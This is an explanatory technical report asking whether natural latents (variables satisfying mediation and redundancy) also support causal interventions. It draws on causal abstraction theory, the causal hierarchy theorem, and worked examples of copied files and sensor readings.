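# Do natural latents support causal interventions?

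## What natural latents are and what it means to intervene on one

A natural latent is a variable that captures what the parts of a system have in common. Anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at another, and anyone can work out its value from a single part. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. The idea belongs to research on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide range of minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same high-level concepts.

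Both properties concern a probability distribution, that is, how often the parts take each combination of values. People also use concepts to act. Someone who understands temperature expects a stove to raise it and expects particular effects to follow, so they can set temperature as well as read it. No published theorem seems to settle whether natural latents support this second use, so the answer has to draw on the papers on natural latents, the separate theory of causal abstraction, and short calculations. Calculations without a named author are new to this report.

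### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a system has parts X1, X2, ..., Xn, such as patches of a photograph or batches of coin flips. A latent Λ is an additional variable that is not directly observed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) impose two conditions on Λ in *Natural Latents*.

The condition they call mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another once Λ is known:

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ)

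If this holds only approximately, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in bits, between the true joint distribution and the one the formula would produce. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. With two parts, the error equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information X1 still provides about X2 once Λ is known.

Redundancy requires that each part alone should reveal Λ. In the exact case there are functions f1, f2, ... with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) and so on. In the approximate case,

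H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every part Xi

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing Xi. The entropy of a fair coin toss is one bit before you see the result and zero afterward.

A toy system makes both conditions easy to check by hand. Take three independent fair bits S, A and B, and let X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B). Each part holds a copy of S and a private bit of its own. Call this the shared-bit system. Four candidates for the latent score as follows, in bits:

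| Candidate for Λ | Mediation error | Entropy left after seeing X1 | Entropy left after seeing X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the pair (S, A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only S satisfies all the conditions. A constant is trivial to recover, but it omits the shared bit, so X1 and X2 remain correlated. The pair (S, A) explains the correlation, but it cannot be recovered from X2 because X2 does not contain the private bit A.

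Now suppose X2's copy of S is wrong one time in a hundred. Mediation still holds exactly, because the copying noise is independent of X1, but H(S | X2) rises to about 0.08 bits, so S is a natural latent to within that error.

In the exact case, redundancy means that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, and mediation means that the parts are independent apart from this constraint. Of the sixteen pairs of values for X1 and X2 in the shared-bit system, eight never occur because the two copies of S would disagree. Exact natural latents are fragile because they depend on such combinations being impossible.

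Many systems have no useful natural latent. For example, two flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, but a single flip is only weak evidence of the bias. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post, gives this as a case where no natural latent exists to a good approximation. Replacing each flip with a batch of a thousand flips mostly solves the problem, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias accurately.

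### Why there is only one

The main theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper is that if the parts are independent given a variable Λ (mediation), and a variable R can be recovered from each part alone (redundancy), then Λ determines R. When these conditions hold only approximately, H(R | Λ) is at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of R.

With two parts, the intuition is that mediation lets X1 and X2 share information only through Λ, which *Natural Latents: The Math* pictures as a pipe between them. By redundancy, both parts contain the value of R, so R is shared information and must be present in Λ.

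Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams. For two parts, there is a shorter proof using information theory. In this proof, ε1 denotes H(R | X1) and ε2 denotes H(R | X2).

1. Split the uncertainty about R: H(R | Λ) = I(R; X1 | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X1). The last term is at most ε1, since extra knowledge never raises entropy on average.
2. Adding X2 can only increase the information shared with X1, so I(R; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(R, X2; X1 | Λ). By the chain rule, the right-hand side equals I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(R; X1 | Λ, X2).
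3. I(X2; X1 | Λ) is the mediation error. I(R; X1 | Λ, X2) cannot exceed the uncertainty about R that remains once X2 is known, which is at most ε2.

Adding up, H(R | Λ) is at most the mediation error plus ε1 + ε2.

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin a thousand times, then another thousand, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Let R be the median of her first batch, which records the side that came up more often. The two batches are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch fully determines R, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The general bound then implies that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping ε1 and ε2 separate, as in the proof above, halves this to 0.058 bits.

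It follows that the natural latent over a given set of parts is unique, except for how its values are labeled. If Λ and Λ' are both natural latents over the same parts, both satisfy mediation and redundancy, so each determines the other. When these conditions hold only approximately, each has a small entropy given the other.

The same theorem lets agents translate between their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the distribution of X1 and X2 but explain it with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that makes X1 and X2 independent. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. X1 is itself a mediator between X1 and X2, because once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about it. X2 is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob could have chosen either one. Alice's latent must then be a function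 of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This is a strong result from weak assumptions, and the hoped-for applications are translation between humans and AI systems and between old and new scientific theories. But it assumes only that Alice and Bob agree about what they will observe. It assumes nothing about what either of them expects to happen if someone intervenes to change X1.

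*Natural Latents: The Math* used a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy, which lets the latent also carry noise unrelated to the parts. The entropy condition above defines the "deterministic" version. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error, but they withdrew it because one step was invalid. A machine-checked proof for two parts followed on 11 August 2026, though its bound on the deterministic latent's error is a much larger multiple of the stochastic latent's error.

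### Arrows that make no causal claim

The diagrams in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper look causal. The mediation diagram has arrows from Λ to every part. The redundancy diagram has arrows from a part to Λ (in fact to two copies of Λ, their notation for a variable that the part fully determines). If these arrows represented causation, a natural latent would be both a cause and an effect of each of its parts.

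In an appendix, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they take the joint distribution as given and use diagrams to express its properties, not to make causal claims. A distribution "satisfies" a diagram if it factorises in the way the arrows indicate. By Bayes' rule, P(Λ) P(X1 | Λ) equals P(X1) P(Λ | X1), so any distribution that satisfies Λ → X1 also satisfies X1 → Λ. An arrow does not even imply that two variables are related, since, as they point out, a distribution in which all variables are independent satisfies every diagram. Readers should be equally careful not to assume that information "going through" a latent describes a causal process.

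The definition of a latent also doesn't specify any causal relationships. *Natural Latents: The Math* defines a latent over X by the conditional distribution P(Λ | X), which amounts to a rule for reading a value of Λ off the parts. We can't tell from this rule alone what would happen to the parts if someone changed the value of Λ.

### Seeing and setting

A structural causal model specifies the effects of interventions, which a distribution alone does not. It consists of an equation for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its causes and some noise, and a distribution over the noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The model therefore yields one distribution for the undisturbed system and one for each intervention.

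*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes a room with two light bulbs and a window. Three noise terms, each a fair coin flip, determine whether the first bulb is on (B1 = E1), whether the second bulb is on (B2 = E2), and whether daylight comes in (E3). The room is lit if a bulb is on or daylight comes in, so L = OR(B1, B2, E3).

Someone who sees that the first bulb is off expects light with probability 3/4, and someone who removes the bulb, do(B1 = 0), should expect the same. Observing and intervening give the same probability here because nothing affects both the first bulb and the other sources of light.

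Observing and intervening give different probabilities when we reason from the light back to a bulb. Someone who sees light in the room should believe that the first bulb is on with probability 4/7, since seven of the eight equally likely combinations give light and the bulb is on in four of those. Suppose instead that someone carries a torch into the room, which forces L = 1. (Rubenstein and colleagues allow only the removal of bulbs, so the torch is an addition to their example.) This removes the equation for L but leaves B1 = E1 in place. The probability that the first bulb is on remains 1/2, because the light has no effect on the bulb.

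The undisturbed distribution over B1 and L is not enough to tell which of the two behaves this way. A natural latent satisfies conditions on that kind of distribution, so any conclusion about interventions has to come from additional causal knowledge.

### Setting a variable that is only a summary

The meaning of do(S = 1) is clear if S in the shared-bit system is a physical bit with its own equation and the two parts copy it. But S might instead be a macro-variable, a coarse quantity computed from X1 and X2. The model then has no equation for S that an intervention could replace, so S can only be set through a micro-intervention, which sets X1 and X2 to values that produce the desired S. Four settings of X1 and X2 produce S = 1, one for each combination of A and B.

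Rubenstein and colleagues worked out when a coarse model is a faithful causal account of a detailed one. Let τ be the function that turns a detailed state X into a coarse state Y. Let ω be a second function, which pairs each allowed intervention i on the detailed model with an intervention ω(i) on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

P(τ(X) | do(i)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))) for every allowed intervention i

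On the left side, we intervene on the details and then summarise, while on the right we summarise first and then intervene on the coarse model. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) calls this requirement interventional consistency and describes it as interventions and transformations commuting. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that ω map at least one detailed intervention to each coarse intervention, and that it preserve order, so if one intervention extends another by setting more variables, their coarse counterparts must stand in the same relation.

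Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with an election. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can air. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33, and records who won. Members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. If the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, the coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one, so predicting 99 votes and adding them up gives the same distribution as predicting the totals directly. If someone can also force voter 3 to vote yes, it is no longer clear which coarse intervention would match, because forcing one vote leaves the group's total uncertain, while intervening on the total would hold it at one number.

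So the result depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern think the definition is too permissive for two other reasons. A well-chosen probability distribution can hide differences between the models, and because ω is chosen separately, a convenient choice can hide differences between interventions. They propose a series of stricter notions. A *uniform transformation* compares deterministic models, so no distribution can hide their differences. In an *abstraction*, τ determines which interventions correspond. *Strong abstraction* considers all potential interventions in the model, not just the allowed ones. *Constructive abstraction* also requires τ to group the detailed variables and map each group to one coarse variable. They expect this last notion to be the most useful in practice.

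They also give a warning that matters a great deal for natural latents. Nobody should merge X, Y and Z into the sum X + Y + Z if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The general form of this requirement goes by the name of the abstract invariance condition. For any two detailed settings x and x' and any coarse outcome Z,

if τ(x) = τ(x'), then P(Z | do(X = x)) = P(Z | do(X = x'))

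The shared-bit system can violate it if we add only an alarm that rings whenever A = 1. Setting X1 to (1, 0) and setting it to (1, 1) both put a 1 in its copy of S, but only the second rings the alarm. "The effect of setting S to 1" is then not well defined, although the distribution of X1 and X2 is unchanged and S is still a perfect natural latent over them.

### Three tests for a latent under intervention

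"Supports intervention" can mean several things, and a latent may satisfy one meaning while failing another. Three tests keep them apart.

1. **Every way of setting the latent to a value has the same effect.** This is the abstract invariance condition applied to Λ, for whichever outcomes and micro-interventions are under consideration.
2. **That effect equals what conditioning on the value predicts.** In symbols, P(Z | do(Λ = λ)) = P(Z | Λ = λ) for the outcomes Z of interest.
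3. **After the intervention the parts still agree on the latent, and it is still natural.**

An exact transformation is relevant only to the first test. If ω maps two micro-interventions to the same coarse intervention, the equation requires their coarse effects to be equal, but those effects need not match anything in the undisturbed data. In the example of the light in the room, forcing L = 1 always gives the first bulb a probability of 1/2, but an observer who relied on past correlations would have predicted 4/7. People can still set such a latent, but they have to learn the effects by experiment or from a causal model. An observer can use the distribution that made a latent natural to predict the result of setting it only if the latent also passes the second test.

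The third test should use the reading rules f1 and f2 that worked before the intervention, because once Λ is fixed at a single value, its entropy is zero and the redundancy formula holds trivially, whatever state the parts are in. After the intervention, f1(X1) and f2(X2) should both return the chosen value, and the parts should be independent given that value. If someone overwrites the copy of S in X1 with a 1, and nothing in the system carries the change over to X2, then half the time X2 still holds a 0. In those cases, f1(X1) and f2(X2) give different values for what used to be a single variable.

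## One bit stored in two places: the same distribution under three causal structures

Removing the private bits from the shared-bit system leaves two parts, X1 and X2, that always hold the same fair bit. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A file on a laptop and a file on a server are like this if they match whenever anyone compares them.

The match could come about in at least three ways. The laptop might back up to the server, the server might sync to the laptop, or both might download the file from somewhere else. If U is a fair coin flip, the three structural causal models are:

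| Structure | Equations | Chance that X2 = 1 after do(X1 = 1) | Chance that X1 = 1 after do(X2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 copies X1 | X1 = U, X2 = X1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| X1 copies X2 | X2 = U, X1 = X2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both copy a common cause C | C = U, X1 = C, X2 = C | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When X2 copies X1, do(X1 = 1) replaces X1 = U and leaves X2 = X1 in place, so X2 becomes 1. But do(X2 = 1) replaces the copying equation, and X1 remains a coin flip. When X1 copies X2, the roles are swapped. When both copy a common cause C, forcing either part has no effect on C, and the other part still copies C.

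The shared bit, Λ, is an exact natural latent in all three models. Given Λ, X1 and X2 are both constant and therefore independent, so the mediation error is zero. Each part equals Λ, so the redundancy error is also zero. Both errors depend only on the joint distribution, which is the same in all three models.

Observing X1 = 1 guarantees that X2 = 1 under all three models, but forcing X1 = 1 guarantees it only if X2 copies X1. The models therefore imply three different sets of answers despite sharing one joint distribution. Naturality depends only on that distribution, so no theorem can derive the numbers in the table from naturality alone.

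Adding more parts doesn't remove the ambiguity. If n parts all hold the same bit, any of them could be the original, or they could all copy something outside the system. The ambiguity also remains when the copies are imperfect. Suppose the two parts disagree one time in a hundred. All three structures can still produce the same joint distribution, but the chance that X2 = 1 after do(X1 = 1) is 0.99, 1/2 and 1/2 respectively. Two agents could hold different models from this table and never disagree about an observation, which will matter for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

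### How far the distribution narrows the answer

The joint distribution does restrict P(X2 = 1 | do(X1 = 1)) to between 1/2 and 1. Half the time, X1 would have been 1 anyway, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing and X2 is 1 as usual. The other half of the time, X1 would have been 0, and we can't learn from observation what X2 would do if X1 were forced to 1 instead. The models in the table give the two ends of this range, and a model in which X2 sometimes copies X1 and sometimes copies C would fall in between.

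Bounds of this kind are standard in causal inference, but they are weak here. If the shared value is one of k equally likely values, setting X1 to a particular value guarantees only that X2 matches it with probability at least 1/k. This bound is close to zero when the latent carries a lot of information.

Private detail weakens the guarantee further. In the full shared-bit system, X1 = (1, 0) occurs a quarter of the time, so do(X1 = (1, 0)) guarantees only that X2's copy of S is 1 with probability at least 1/4. Without any intervention, that probability is 1/2. So setting one part's copy to 1 could, in some models, make the other part's copy less likely to be 1.

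*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an effect reversing in this way. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. But a quarter of all patients are naturally resistant to the disease, and they are the ones with the symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug. The drug harms everyone else. If every patient took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The example contains no natural latent, but it shows that an action can have a strong positive correlation with an outcome and still make that outcome less likely.

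### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The same chapter sorts causal questions into three layers: what we observe, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened if something had been different (counterfactuals). The answers in a lower layer almost never determine the answers in a higher one (the chapter's Causal Hierarchy Theorem).

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives "almost never" a precise meaning. The interventional layer *collapses* to the observational layer for a model M if every model with the same observational distribution as M also has the same interventional distributions. Now represent each model as a point in a space, with models that match on all three layers sharing a point. By the theorem, the models for which collapse happens have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in this space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The theorem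 therefore allows exceptions. Where collapse fails, the observational distribution leaves at least one interventional question open, but not necessarily all of them.

There is a complication for natural latents. An exact natural latent that carries any information makes some combinations of the parts impossible, and models with impossible combinations also have measure zero. The theorem on its own can't rule out that these are exactly the exceptional models. Two other considerations do:

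- The table above is a direct counterexample, since it contains an exact natural latent and the interventional answers still differ.
- For the step from observations to interventions, "almost never" can be strengthened to "never". Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that if hidden common causes are possible, observational data alone can never determine the model.

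Approximate natural latents avoid the complication altogether. They don't require any combination to be impossible, so the models that have them fill some volume, and the theorem applies to almost all of those models.

The problem remains at coarser levels of description, which matters because natural latents are often macro-variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves a version of the theorem for coarse models. Even if a coarse model matches a detailed one on every observation, it is guaranteed to match on interventions only for a measure-zero set of detailed models.

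In the two-file example, specifying which of the three models is true takes at most log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, but the missing information can be large in other cases. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models of increasing size n in which the gap between observational and interventional information grows in proportion to n², even with unlimited observational data.

An assumption about mechanisms closes the gap. For example, Ibeling and Icard point out that observational data are enough to identify the model if we assume that there are no hidden common causes, the equations are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. None of these assumptions follows from mediation or redundancy.

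### Setting one copy or all of them

Exact redundancy requires f1(X1) = f2(X2), so a change to one part that doesn't reach the other can make these two values of the latent differ, which fails the third test. This happens more often the more equally likely values the latent has, from half the time for a fair bit to 999 times in 1,000 for a latent with a thousand values.

Setting both parts together avoids the problem. After do(X1 = 1, X2 = 1), both parts hold a 1 in all three models, because the intervention replaces every equation on which the models disagree. If people can only set both parts together, all three models predict every outcome correctly, so no available experiment can distinguish them. If people can also change one part at a time, the models' predictions differ.

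So whether the bit "supports intervention" depends on the list of allowed interventions as well as on the causal structure:

| Allowed interventions | X2 copies X1 | X1 copies X2 | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X1 only | all three tests pass | parts can disagree | parts can disagree |
| Set X2 only | parts can disagree | all three tests pass | parts can disagree |
| Set both to the same value | all three tests pass | all three tests pass | all three tests pass |

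These results take X1 and X2 as the only outcomes of interest. They also depend on which interventions are on the list. If both "set X1" and "set X2" are included, the first test fails even when X2 copies X1, because the two ways of setting the bit have different effects. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) handles this dependence by explicitly specifying an admissible family of interventions.

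Setting X1 and X2 jointly also has limits. Suppose a third file, Z, also copies the common cause C. Observing a 1 in X1 and X2 makes it certain that Z holds a 1. Overwriting X1 and X2 with 1s leaves the probability that Z holds a 1 at 1/2, so the second test fails for Z. Changing C would update all three files, but someone who knows only the distribution of X1 and X2 doesn't know that C exists or where to find it. Extra copies make a latent easier to read, but someone who can't reach the source has to change each copy separately.

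### Counting only the actions that leave the parts' relation to the latent alone

One could object that forcing X1 alone, when both files copy C, is not an intervention on the latent, because it changes one copy of the bit and breaks the relation between the bit and X2. On this view, an action is an intervention on Λ only if it changes Λ and leaves P(parts | Λ) unchanged.

This sounds like the usual definition, which replaces one equation and keeps the others. It also ensures that the second test passes. If an action fixes Λ at λ and leaves P(parts | Λ) unchanged, the parts end up with the distribution P(parts | Λ = λ), as conditioning predicts. This follows from arithmetic alone, whatever the causal structure is, so someone could use the same rule to defend a false claim. Suppose the laptop file copies the server file, but someone insists that the server file copies the laptop file. They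 overwrite the laptop file and find that the server file hasn't changed. They can reply that the overwriting must have disturbed P(server | laptop), so it didn't count as an intervention on the laptop file.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A as well, so he tries again. When an attempt finally leaves A's distribution unchanged, she takes this as confirmation, although she would have rejected any attempt that changed it.

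They separate actions in the world from interventions in a causal model. An *interpretation* is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Under the interpretation they call circular, an action counts as a given intervention if it gives the targeted variables the right distribution given their causes, leaves every other variable's distribution given its causes unchanged, and adds no dependencies that the model's diagram excludes. They prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its outcome is the one the model predicts for that intervention. Under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the observational data therefore passes every experimental test.

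The objection about Λ applies this circular rule to the mediation diagram, with the arrows from Λ to the parts read as causal. The diagram X1 → Λ → X2 fits the same data, so it would pass too.

A cleverer rule might seem to solve this, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove an impossibility result. They list four properties that one might want from an interpretation:

1. If an action produces the distribution that the model gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
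2. One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies excluded by the diagram doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule with all four properties agrees with the circular rule about every action that changes the distribution. To make causal claims testable, we have to give up at least one of those properties.

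One of their alternatives gives up the second property. It counts forcing X1 to 1 as do(X1 = 1), even if something else happens to X2 at the same time. Observing X2 = 0 afterward then refutes the model in which X2 copies X1. But under this rule, whether a model is refuted depends on which actions people can take. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, Z1 causes Z2, but every available action disturbs both variables in a carefully matched way. For instance, one action sets Z2 to 1 and also raises the probability that Z1 = 1 from 0.5 to 0.6. The model with the arrow reversed correctly predicts the results of all the available actions, while the model with the true arrow does not.

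The theory of causal abstraction also faces this difficulty. Its function ω maps detailed interventions to coarse ones, but someone still has to decide which actions carry out the detailed interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this leads to an infinite regress, because the decision seems to need an even more detailed model. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where it is clear what it means to set a neuron's activation.

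The objection is still useful if we describe the action without referring to its result, as in "overwrite the laptop file" or "replace the file at the source". An experiment can then test whether each action leaves P(parts | Λ) unchanged. If both files copy a common source, replacing the file at the source leaves it unchanged, but overwriting the laptop file does not.

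## A sensor and the quantity it measures: equal information, different effects

In the two-file example, the shared bit was computed from the files. A latent can also be something in the world that the parts only record, such as a patient's blood pressure. Both the quantity and its record can then qualify as natural latents. They carry almost the same information, but changing the record does not change the quantity.

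### Two natural latents over the same readings

Suppose a quantity T is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a sensor takes 800 readings of it. Each reading is T plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single reading reduces the uncertainty about T only slightly, from 1 bit to about 0.97 bits.

We divide the readings into two batches of 400, X1 and X2. Averaging 400 readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 5/√400 = 0.25. A batch's mean has the wrong sign only if the averaged noise is at least four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens with probability 0.00003. We write S1 for the sign of the first batch's mean and S2 for the sign of the second's.

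T and S1 score as follows, in bits:

| Candidate for Λ | Mediation error | Entropy left after seeing X1 | Entropy left after seeing X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, the true value | 0 | at most 0.0005 | at most 0.0005 |
| S1, the sign of the first mean | at most 0.0005 | 0 | at most 0.001 |

The batches are exactly independent given T, because their noise is independent. Someone who guesses T from the sign of either mean is wrong with probability p = 0.00003, and the entropy of an error that rare is

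p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0005 bits

S1 can be computed exactly from the first batch. It can be estimated from the second batch using S2, which differs from S1 about 6 times in 100,000. S1 also approximately mediates between X1 and X2, because X1 carries information about X2 only through T, and S1 almost determines T. So I(X1; X2 | S1) is at most H(T | S1), which is 0.0005 bits.

T and S1 are therefore both very good approximate natural latents, and the uniqueness theorem implies that each nearly determines the other. In this example, they indeed differ only about once in 32,000 runs, and knowing either one leaves 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about the other.

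It matters that S1 is only a sign, because the exact mean of the first batch contains detail that the second batch doesn't. Even rounded to one decimal place, that mean has about 3.4 bits of uncertainty left after we see X2. The mean of all 800 readings has a different problem. The batches aren't independent given it, because anyone who also knows the first batch's mean can calculate the second's. In the comments on *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth describes the same problem with a die, where the overall frequencies and every roll but one reveal the missing roll. He avoids this by using a random draw from the plausible values of the die's bias as the latent. The randomness removes the fine detail, as keeping only the sign does here.

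### Changing the value and changing the record

In the sensor's causal model, T is a coin flip that nothing else affects, and each reading is T plus its own noise. Setting T = +1 replaces the coin flip. Setting S1 = +1 means overwriting the first batch of readings with numbers whose mean is positive.

| What happens | Chance that T = +1 | Chance that S2 = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| We observe T = +1 | 1 | 0.99997 |
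| We set T = +1 | 1 | 0.99997 |
| We observe S1 = +1 | 0.99997 | 0.99994 |
| We overwrite the first batch so that S1 = +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

T passes all three tests, to within the small error it already had. It has its own equation, so there is only one way to set it. Setting it has the effect that conditioning predicts, and both batches then give the new value almost every time.

S1 does worse. If the outcomes of interest are T and the second batch, S1 passes the first test only because overwriting the first batch, however it is done, has no effect on them. It fails the second test because the probability that S2 is +1 is close to one under conditioning, but the actual probability is one half. It also fails the third because the two batches now disagree half the time.

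The uniqueness theorem still holds here. It bounds the entropy of T given S1 in the undisturbed distribution, where the first batch is a measurement of T. Overwriting the batch breaks that connection and raises the entropy from 0.0005 bits to 1 bit. Uniqueness guarantees that two natural latents carry the same information, but not that they have the same causes or effects.

Better measurement doesn't help either. With 1,600 readings in each batch, the sign of a mean is wrong less than once in 10^15 runs, so T and S1 are practically identical to any observer. But overwriting the first batch still leaves T at 50/50.

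This makes "intervene on the natural latent" ambiguous. Under the theorem, T, S1, S2 and the sign of the overall mean are all the same natural latent, up to tiny errors. But setting T changes both batches, while overwriting the first batch changes only S1 and overwriting the second changes only S2, though either overwrite may also change the overall sign.

We should choose the version that causes the others, but as with the two files, the joint distribution doesn't reveal which version that is. We knew for the sensor only because we were told that it was a sensor. Suppose instead that the first batch is a list of 400 noisy commands to a heater. The heater reads the commands and adopts the setting T with probability P(T | X1), and the second batch consists of readings of that setting. This system can have the same joint distribution as the sensor, but overwriting the commands with a typical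 positive batch would change T and the second batch, while setting T directly would leave the first batch unchanged.

In *Examples of Causal Abstraction*, a list of test cases from December 2019, Wentworth calls a variable that estimates another variable an "embedded map". His simplest example is a statistic calculated from repeated measurements and included in the causal model as a separate variable. He uses it to ask "when can we use the map in place of the territory?" We can use S1 in place of T when predicting but not when acting.

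He also distinguishes interventions that change one of several similar components from those that change all of them in the same way, and notes that a variable inside the system might detect some interventions. Our two batches give an example. In the undisturbed system, S1 and S2 disagree about once in 16,000 runs, so a disagreement is good evidence that someone has tampered with the readings. Changing T, or overwriting both batches consistently, causes no such disagreement.

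### Wentworth's medical sensor

A post by Wentworth from the same month examines a similar device in more detail. A patient has a physiological quantity with a constant true value T. A sensor takes measurements M1, ..., Mn, each with an independent error, and averages them. Starting and stopping the device adds a little more error, and the user sees only the final number, Y.

In the detailed causal model, T affects every measurement and the measurements together affect Y. Wentworth simplifies this in two steps. He first treats the measurements as one variable, a list, which is only a change in bookkeeping. Then he replaces the list with its average, M. The result is a chain, T → M → Y, and he asks which "counterfactual queries" about the chain have the same answers as in the detailed model. (He explains in a comment that he doesn't usually distinguish counterfactuals from interventions, so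 these are do() operations.)

Setting T and setting Y both work as before. Setting M is more complicated because it corresponds to setting all the measurements at once, and many combinations have the same average. For example, four hundred measurements average 1 if all are 1, or if half are −4 and half are 6. Wentworth points out that every allowed value of M still corresponds to at least one setting of the measurements, so the chain never requires an impossible setting.

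The choice among these settings doesn't affect the displayed number, because Y depends on the measurements only through their average. But if a warning light came on when the measurements were too scattered, the effect of "setting M to 1" on the light would be undefined, just as the alarm left the effect of setting S undefined in the shared-bit system. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) identifies this as a major limitation of most definitions of causal abstraction and proposes a more general kind, called projected abstractions, to cover such cases.

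The average can also lose information about T, even without a warning light. Wentworth objects that P(T | M) need not equal P(T | M1, ..., Mn), because the average keeps everything relevant to Y but not necessarily everything relevant to T. For example, suppose the sensor is noisier when the true value is high, with the standard deviation of the error equal to T. The scatter of the measurements is then evidence about T. If two sets of measurements have the same average, the more scattered one suggests a higher true value.

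He fixes this by putting the missing information into M. For many common distributions, including the normal, a sum f(M1) + ... + f(Mn), for a suitable function f, contains all the information the measurements give about T. This sum is called a sufficient statistic. In the example with varying noise, f(m) is the pair (m, m²), so M must include both the sum of the measurements and the sum of their squares. In the two-batch example, where the noise is normal with a fixed standard deviation, the average was already sufficient.

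With the larger M, every probabilistic question about T, M and Y has the same answer in the chain as in the detailed model, including after an intervention. Interventions on T, M and Y still work as they did before.

Wentworth then adds the individual measurements back to the model as a list, with an arrow from M to the list. This works because M now contains everything in the measurements that is relevant to T or Y. We can then use the model to compute quantities like P(T | M1), which we could not do with the chain alone. But the arrow points the wrong way for a causal interpretation, since the device calculates M from the measurements.

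This is why some interventions still fail. Setting M1 alone doesn't easily correspond to anything in the simplified model. If we force one of 400 measurements to 100, the average rises by about 0.25 but still varies with the other 399, so no single value of M represents the change. Forcing one vote in Beckers and Halpern's election caused the same problem. We also can't intervene directly on the attached list, and have to intervene on M instead. The model still gives correct probabilities for the measurements when we intervene on another variable, such as T.

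Wentworth also admitted that he had no useful interpretation of P(M1, ..., Mn | M) once someone has set M. He later suggested defining the intervention as a random choice among the detailed states that have the desired summary. The choice could follow a different distribution to match the physical machine that carries out the intervention. This makes "set M" well defined, but it requires an added assumption about how M is set.

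He calls the repaired version "natural" because it still works as part of a larger model. The measurements affect and reflect the rest of the world only through T and Y, so a summary that is adequate for those two is adequate for everything beyond them. If M kept only the average, answers about other variables could be wrong too. For instance, a doctor inferring the cause of a high T might need the information in the scatter.

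"Natural" had a different meaning here than in the later theory. M makes the measurements independent of T, which resembles mediation, but T alone doesn't determine the exact average, so redundancy fails. The model also started with a causal diagram containing the arrow T → M. Setting M removes that arrow and correctly leaves T unchanged. Someone who had only the joint distribution and treated T and M as interchangeable would wrongly conclude that setting M changes T.

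### What the early work required

The sensor post is part of a series that Wentworth opened with *What is Abstraction?*. In that first post, he defined an abstract model by the questions it should answer correctly. He said that for causal models, these should include questions about do() operations, and that his main short-term research topic was which abstractions support large classes of these operations.

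*Why is abstraction useful?* contains a more precise version. Wentworth wants a summary f(X) of some variable X to keep whatever is relevant to variables far away, and he gives two meanings of "relevant". For prediction, the requirement is

P(far away | f(X)) = P(far away | X)

For planning, the summary must also be enough to predict the effects of interventions:

P(far away | do(f(X) = f(x))) = P(far away | do(X = x))

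The notation do(f(X) = f(x)) means setting X to any value whose summary is f(x). For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan to reach the highway by noon and choose the route through the Bay Area later, provided the details of that route don't affect the rest of the trip. Both equations are meant to hold even if someone also intervenes on the distant variables, since the driver may want to compare routes within Los Angeles.

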